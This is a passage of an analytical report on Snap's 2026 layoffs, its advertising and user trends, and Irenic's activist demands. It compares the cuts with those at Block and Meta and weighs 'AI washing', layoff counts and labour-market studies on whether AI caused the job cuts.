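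Spiegel made growth in advertising revenue Snap's top business priority after safety. He wrote that growth of 15% a year instead of 5% would produce "a lot more net income", since most extra advertising revenue becomes profit. Advertising brought in about $5.2 billion in 2025, so ten more points of growth would add around $520 million in revenue in the first year, slightly more than the promised savings from the cuts. After three years, the difference in annual revenue would be almost $1.9 billion. Faster growth would also keep adding to profit, while Snap can't repeat a 16% layoff every year.

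### Why the shares fell in November

Advertising revenue grew by 4% in the third quarter, according to results published on 4 November, which was below even the lower growth rate in Spiegel's example. It had grown by 9% in the second quarter, entirely because the average price of an ad rose by about 10%. Spending around the football World Cup and a comparison with a weak quarter in 2025 helped second-quarter growth.

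Ads aimed at immediate purchases did well, and revenue from ads for in-app purchases grew by more than 54%. But brand advertising, which companies use to make themselves better known, declined. Snap executive Ronan Harris attributed this mainly to lower spending by makers of packaged consumer goods in the United States and the Middle East, AlphaSense reports. Economic conditions can't easily explain Snap's longer-term weakness, though, because Meta's advertising revenue grew by 27% in the second quarter and Reddit's by 64%.

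Snapchat had 495 million daily users in the third quarter, only 2 million more than in the second. Hutchinson (2026), in *Snapchat posts modest user increase in Q3*, noted that the increase came entirely from outside North America and Europe. Revenue per user in that region, which Snap calls Rest of World, was about a tenth of North America's.

Snap plans to make monthly users its main audience measure from early 2027. It had 977 million of them, close to Spiegel's goal of a billion. Snap argues that daily use has been a stable share of monthly use, and its figures support this. About 51% of monthly users opened the app on an average day, the same as a year earlier. The new measure will still draw attention away from daily users, whose number has nearly stopped growing.

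Snap's revenue and daily users missed expectations while its adjusted earnings beat them, according to *Q3營收不及預期 Snap股後重挫* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報. Fóri (2026), in *Snap-Aktie*, reported that the shares fell almost 10% and that analysts cut their price target to $5. Investors apparently cared more about weak growth than about a profit that lower spending had helped produce.

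On 20 November the shares fell another 11% to $4.55, according to Earnings Feed's *SNAP*. More than two weeks had passed since the results, so something else probably caused that drop. The price was 19% lower than on the day before Snap announced the layoffs, and almost the same as the $4.60 closing price on the day Irenic published its letter.

### Specs and Irenic's other demands

Snap unveiled the consumer version of Specs in June, priced at $2,195, and scheduled a launch event in Los Angeles for 16 September. Spiegel told investors that he did not expect mass-market adoption until "towards the end of the decade", because the glasses were still too heavy and expensive. If Specs uses $500 million of cash a year, as Irenic estimated, Snap would have to sell about 228,000 pairs a year to match that amount in revenue, not counting the cost of making them.

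Snap kept its planned spending on Specs within the operating budget it set in April, and Hott said the company would adjust the pace depending on progress with the product, developers and finances. This restrained the project somewhat but fell far short of the spin-off or closure that Irenic wanted. In August, Ross Sandler of Barclays asked whether Snap had ruled out a separate company for Specs. Spiegel gave no clear answer, according to Statementdog's summary of the call.

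It is unclear whether Irenic was satisfied with these results. Shareholders asked no questions at Snap's annual meeting in July, according to Quartr's *Snap (SNAP) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), but Irenic could not have voted on the directors.

Snap had made little progress towards the smaller share count that Irenic's $26.37 target required. It bought back 128 million shares in the year to June 2026 for about $850 million, but it issued about as many new ones, mostly to staff, and ended the year with 1,682 million shares outstanding, the same number as at the start. Including shares promised to employees, the total rose by 3.8% in the year to September, to 1.93 billion. Snap aims to keep that total stable in 2027, while Irenic had wanted to cut the number of shares by almost a quarter.

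## Other layoffs attributed to AI, and what the labour data show

US employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 job cuts announced in the first eleven months of 2026. The strength of Snap's statement as evidence depends partly on how reliable such statements usually are. Block, the payments company that Irenic had cited to Spiegel as an example, cut a much larger share of its staff seven weeks before Snap and made a much bolder claim about AI.

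### Block's cut of more than 40%

Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced on 26 February 2026 that the company would lay off more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus employees. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," he wrote to shareholders, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Spiegel wrote only that AI helped Snap's teams do less repetitive work and move faster.

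Block also had less financial need to cut than Snap. Dorsey wrote that the business was strong, and American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning* noted that he did not mention poor performance. That makes AI a more believable main reason at Block than at Snap, which had never had a profitable year.

But Block had other reasons for the layoffs. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) says Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. Less than three weeks before the announcement, a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2026) said up to 10% of Block's workforce could lose their jobs in a wider overhaul of the business. If those cuts would have happened anyway, they account for up to a quarter of the 4,000.

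Over-hiring is harder to rule out. Block had 13,000 employees in late 2023. Dorsey admitted on X that he had hired too many people during the pandemic by building separate organisations for Square and Cash App, Block's two main businesses. DL News (2026) reported that he said Block had corrected this by mid-2024, and that Block had not blamed AI for any of its earlier layoffs.

Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune (2026) that she did not think the cut was "about bloat". Block's gross profit per employee was about $1 million in 2025, and its targets implied about $2 million in 2026. Most of that increase comes from dividing profit among fewer employees. Block later forecast $12.63 billion of gross profit for 2026, which is about $2.1 million each for 6,000 employees and would have been about $1.26 million each for 10,000. The ratio is little evidence of AI's effect unless one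 knows how much of that profit Block would have lost without the other 4,000 people.

### What happened at Block afterwards

Within a few weeks Block had rehired about four people, one of whom said the company had blamed a "clerical error", according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). They were about one in a thousand of those laid off, far too few to suggest that Block regretted the cut. In August Dorsey claimed that Block was developing and shipping products faster than before, according to Adams's *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (2026).

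Block's gross profit rose 22% in the third quarter, and its adjusted operating income rose 92% to $923 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) credits the rise in operating income almost entirely to lending through Cash App, which probably understates the effect of the layoffs. Block expected the February restructuring to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or a little over $200 million a quarter. If all of that counted towards adjusted operating income, it would make up about half of the $442 million increase. Without the savings, adjusted operating income would still have grown by almost 50%.

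On 4 November, the day after publishing these results, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs, but did not disclose how many. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, citing Business Insider, lists customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content among the affected departments. In the internal notice, Block mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not name AI. In February, Dorsey had justified one very large cut by arguing that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust.

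The second round of layoffs fits the view that software keeps taking over support work at Block, and it counts against the idea that the company cut too deeply in February. It also fits a simpler explanation, that Block has made layoffs every year since 2024 and cited AI for the largest. Dorsey himself has given more than one reason. In December, Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reported that he attributed the 4,000 job losses to a chain of command that slowed the flow of information, and that he wanted a company with fewer managers.

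### Meta, with and without the AI argument

Meta's "Year of Efficiency" shows that a technology company can cut many jobs and then do well without replacing those workers with AI. Meta announced 11,000 layoffs in November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another 10,000 the following March. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he had expected the pandemic's surge in online activity to last and had invested too much. According to Meta's annual reports, its staff fell from 86,482 at the end of 2022 to 67,317 a year later, while its net income rose from $23 billion to $39 billion.

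| | Meta, 2022–23 | Block, February 2026 | Snap, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the cut | About 21,000 jobs | Over 4,000 jobs, more than 40% of staff | About 1,000 people, including 16% of full-time employees |
| Finances beforehand | Very profitable, but revenue had stopped growing | Profitable and growing | Growing, but making a loss |
| Main reason given | Over-investment during the pandemic | AI tools and smaller, flatter teams | Priorities and net income, with AI helping the remaining staff |
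| Afterwards | Profit rose sharply; staff back to about 74,000 by the end of 2024 | Profit rose; more layoffs in November | First third-quarter profit; running costs higher than before the cuts |

Snap's third-quarter profit and its engineers' faster output don't prove that AI made the layoffs possible, because companies can also cut jobs when they have more staff than they need or when they drop work that few customers miss. Meta hired again once it was growing, which is a reason to check Snap's 2027 headcount before judging how many of the job cuts are permanent.

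Meta laid people off again in 2026 while investing heavily in AI, as HR Dive noted in May. Its advertising revenue was growing fast, so weak demand is not an obvious explanation. AI can lead such a company to cut jobs even if it does none of the work, because the company wants the money for chips and data centres. Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, made this point when he said that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is".

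At Snap this second mechanism was probably minor, since only a small part of what it saved on staff went to computing.

### AI washing

"AI washing" means attributing a decision to AI when the main reasons were different. Critics adapted the term from "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates its environmental efforts. Chief executives have a motive to blame AI for layoffs, because adopting a new technology early looks better than admitting that they hired too many people or missed a sales target.

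Investors may also reward companies for attributing layoffs to AI. Block's shares rose more than 20% in premarket trading the day after its announcement. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* gives the more extreme example of the shoe company Allbirds, whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a move into AI. Neither case isolates the effect of mentioning AI, because Block also promised much lower costs and Allbirds was changing its business.

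Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, advised readers to look at the exact wording of these announcements. He said in Fortune (2026) that companies often write "We expect that AI will cover this work", which means AI hasn't covered it yet. A company that cuts jobs on that expectation may be sincere, so "washing" isn't quite the right word, but its layoffs aren't evidence of what AI can do. Snap's announcement is somewhat better evidence because Spiegel described what AI was already doing for some of its teams, though he did not identify any eliminated job whose work AI had taken over.

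Companies also have reasons to hide the role of AI. In Fortune (2024), Challenger said his own firm's count of AI-related cuts, then about 4,600, was too low. He said any company that mentioned AI got weeks of bad headlines, so most preferred to "go under the radar". Block's November notice could be an example, as could some of the layoffs that companies attribute to costs. Amazon's finance chief gave costs as the reason when the company cut 16,000 jobs in January 2026.

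How much a statement proves therefore depends on how often companies would make it if it were false. Suppose that AI really makes a quarter of large technology layoffs possible, and that 80% of the companies in that group say so. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The table shows how likely AI is to be a real cause once a company has cited it:

| Share of the other companies that also cite AI | Chance that AI was a real cause |
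| --- | --- |
| 10% | 73% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 28% |

The first row was probably closer to the truth in 2024, when citing AI brought mostly bad publicity. By April 2026 investors liked the explanation and many companies were using it, so Snap's statement was weaker evidence than it would have been in 2024. It was still some evidence, because the chance in every row is higher than the starting 25%.

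### Counting the cuts that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes the most widely quoted figures on layoffs attributed to AI. It tallies the job cuts that US employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason given. AI became a separate category in 2023. The numbers below come from the firm's 2026 reports, with July and the August–October period worked out from its running totals:

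| 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33% |
| August to October | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

The May figure for job cuts attributed to AI was the highest since Challenger, Gray & Christmas began tracking them, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (2026). By the end of November, the year's total for these cuts was 160% higher than at the same point in 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). AI's share of all cuts rose from about 5% to 21%, partly because there were fewer cuts overall. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the eleven months, 41% fewer than a year earlier, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). Large cuts to the federal workforce had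 inflated the 2025 figure.

The monthly figures are too erratic to reflect changes in what AI can do. Employers blamed AI for 1,265 cuts in October and more than sixteen times as many in November. A few big employers can determine the total, and some of their plans extend years ahead. Procter & Gamble, which named AI among its reasons in November, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. CME Group (2026) advises caution with the report partly because it doesn't separate layoffs planned for the short term from later ones.

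The category of "cuts attributed to AI" is also broader than readers will probably assume. Fortune described it in 2024 as including jobs cut to free up money for hiring people with AI skills, not just jobs whose tasks AI had taken over.

The firm records the reasons employers give without checking them, which is the biggest limitation for judging Snap. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) lists Snap, Block and the software company Atlassian among companies that had cited AI for large layoffs. If the April count included all 1,000 people laid off at Snap, they made up about 5% of that month's AI total. Using the total as evidence that Snap was telling the truth would be circular, because the total would be partly based on Snap's own statement.

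### New York's question about automation

In March 2025, New York State began asking employers, in the notices they must file before a mass layoff, whether technological innovation or automation is a reason for the cuts. According to press reports that year, no employer had answered yes. Nationally, Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed 54,836 job cuts to AI in 2025.

The contrast suggests that some companies talk about AI more readily to investors than to a labour department. But an employer can believe that AI makes its teams more productive and still think "automation" doesn't describe why a particular person is leaving. It may also want to avoid the attention it would attract by being the first to answer yes.

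Snap probably never had to answer, because any cuts in New York were presumably too small to require a notice. LayoffTracker lists notices from Snap only in California and Washington.

### What has happened to employment

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the effect should show up in employment data as well as in announcements. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data company Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that "we are not seeing that in the labor data". US unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

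That rules out a collapse in employment, but it is only weak evidence against a smaller effect. The cuts attributed to AI averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Even if AI caused all of the cuts attributed to it, they would barely show up in the unemployment figures.

Researchers can detect smaller effects by comparing jobs that AI could affect a lot with jobs that it could affect little. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, does this using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It compares workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations, and adjusts for changes that affected a whole company at once. The paper reports a 13% relative fall in employment for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations,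 but no such fall for older workers in the same occupations.

In August 2026 the same researchers estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The gap is relative, so it doesn't mean 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. If the two groups started out the same size and employment among the peers grew by 5%, a 19% gap would mean a fall of about 15% in the exposed group. Companies could cause such a fall just by hiring fewer graduates. The paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", which fits Magrini's reading of the data.

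The adjustment for company-wide changes matters because many technology companies started cutting back in late 2022, just as generative AI arrived. Snap and Meta both made large layoffs that year for reasons unrelated to AI. A simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly count part of that slump as an effect of AI. The adjustment removes the effect of a company's general decision to shrink, but not of every other factor that affects junior programmers more than other staff. For example, a company short of money may stop hiring them first, with or without AI.

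Evidence from France is broadly similar. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. French employers seem to have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people while keeping existing staff, although France's stricter dismissal rules may partly explain this.

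A Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else, such as a weak economy, must have caused at least part of the decline. These findings are a reason not to attribute the whole decline in entry-level jobs to AI. They don't directly contradict the American result, because hiring and employment are different measures and companies in the two countries may have adopted AI at different speeds.

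### From national averages to one company

None of these studies can establish why Snap laid people off. Their averages cover thousands of employers, so a small effect could reflect large cuts at a few companies that use AI heavily and none at most others. It could also hide jobs that AI created elsewhere.

Programming is among the occupations most exposed to AI. In the 2025 Stanford paper, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak. More than half of Snap's employees worked in engineering roles, and AI was writing most of their new code. One would expect AI to affect jobs early at such a company, so low national unemployment is a poor reason to dismiss Snap's explanation for the layoffs.

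But the effect of AI on employment that researchers have found is concentrated among young workers, and reduced hiring could account for most of it. That pattern fits Snap's closing of 300 open roles better than its laying off about 842 full-time employees at once. Snap did not publish the ages or seniority of the employees it laid off, but the jobs cut in Washington included a director of engineering. Snap's need for a net profit remains the better explanation for its sudden switch from hiring to layoffs.
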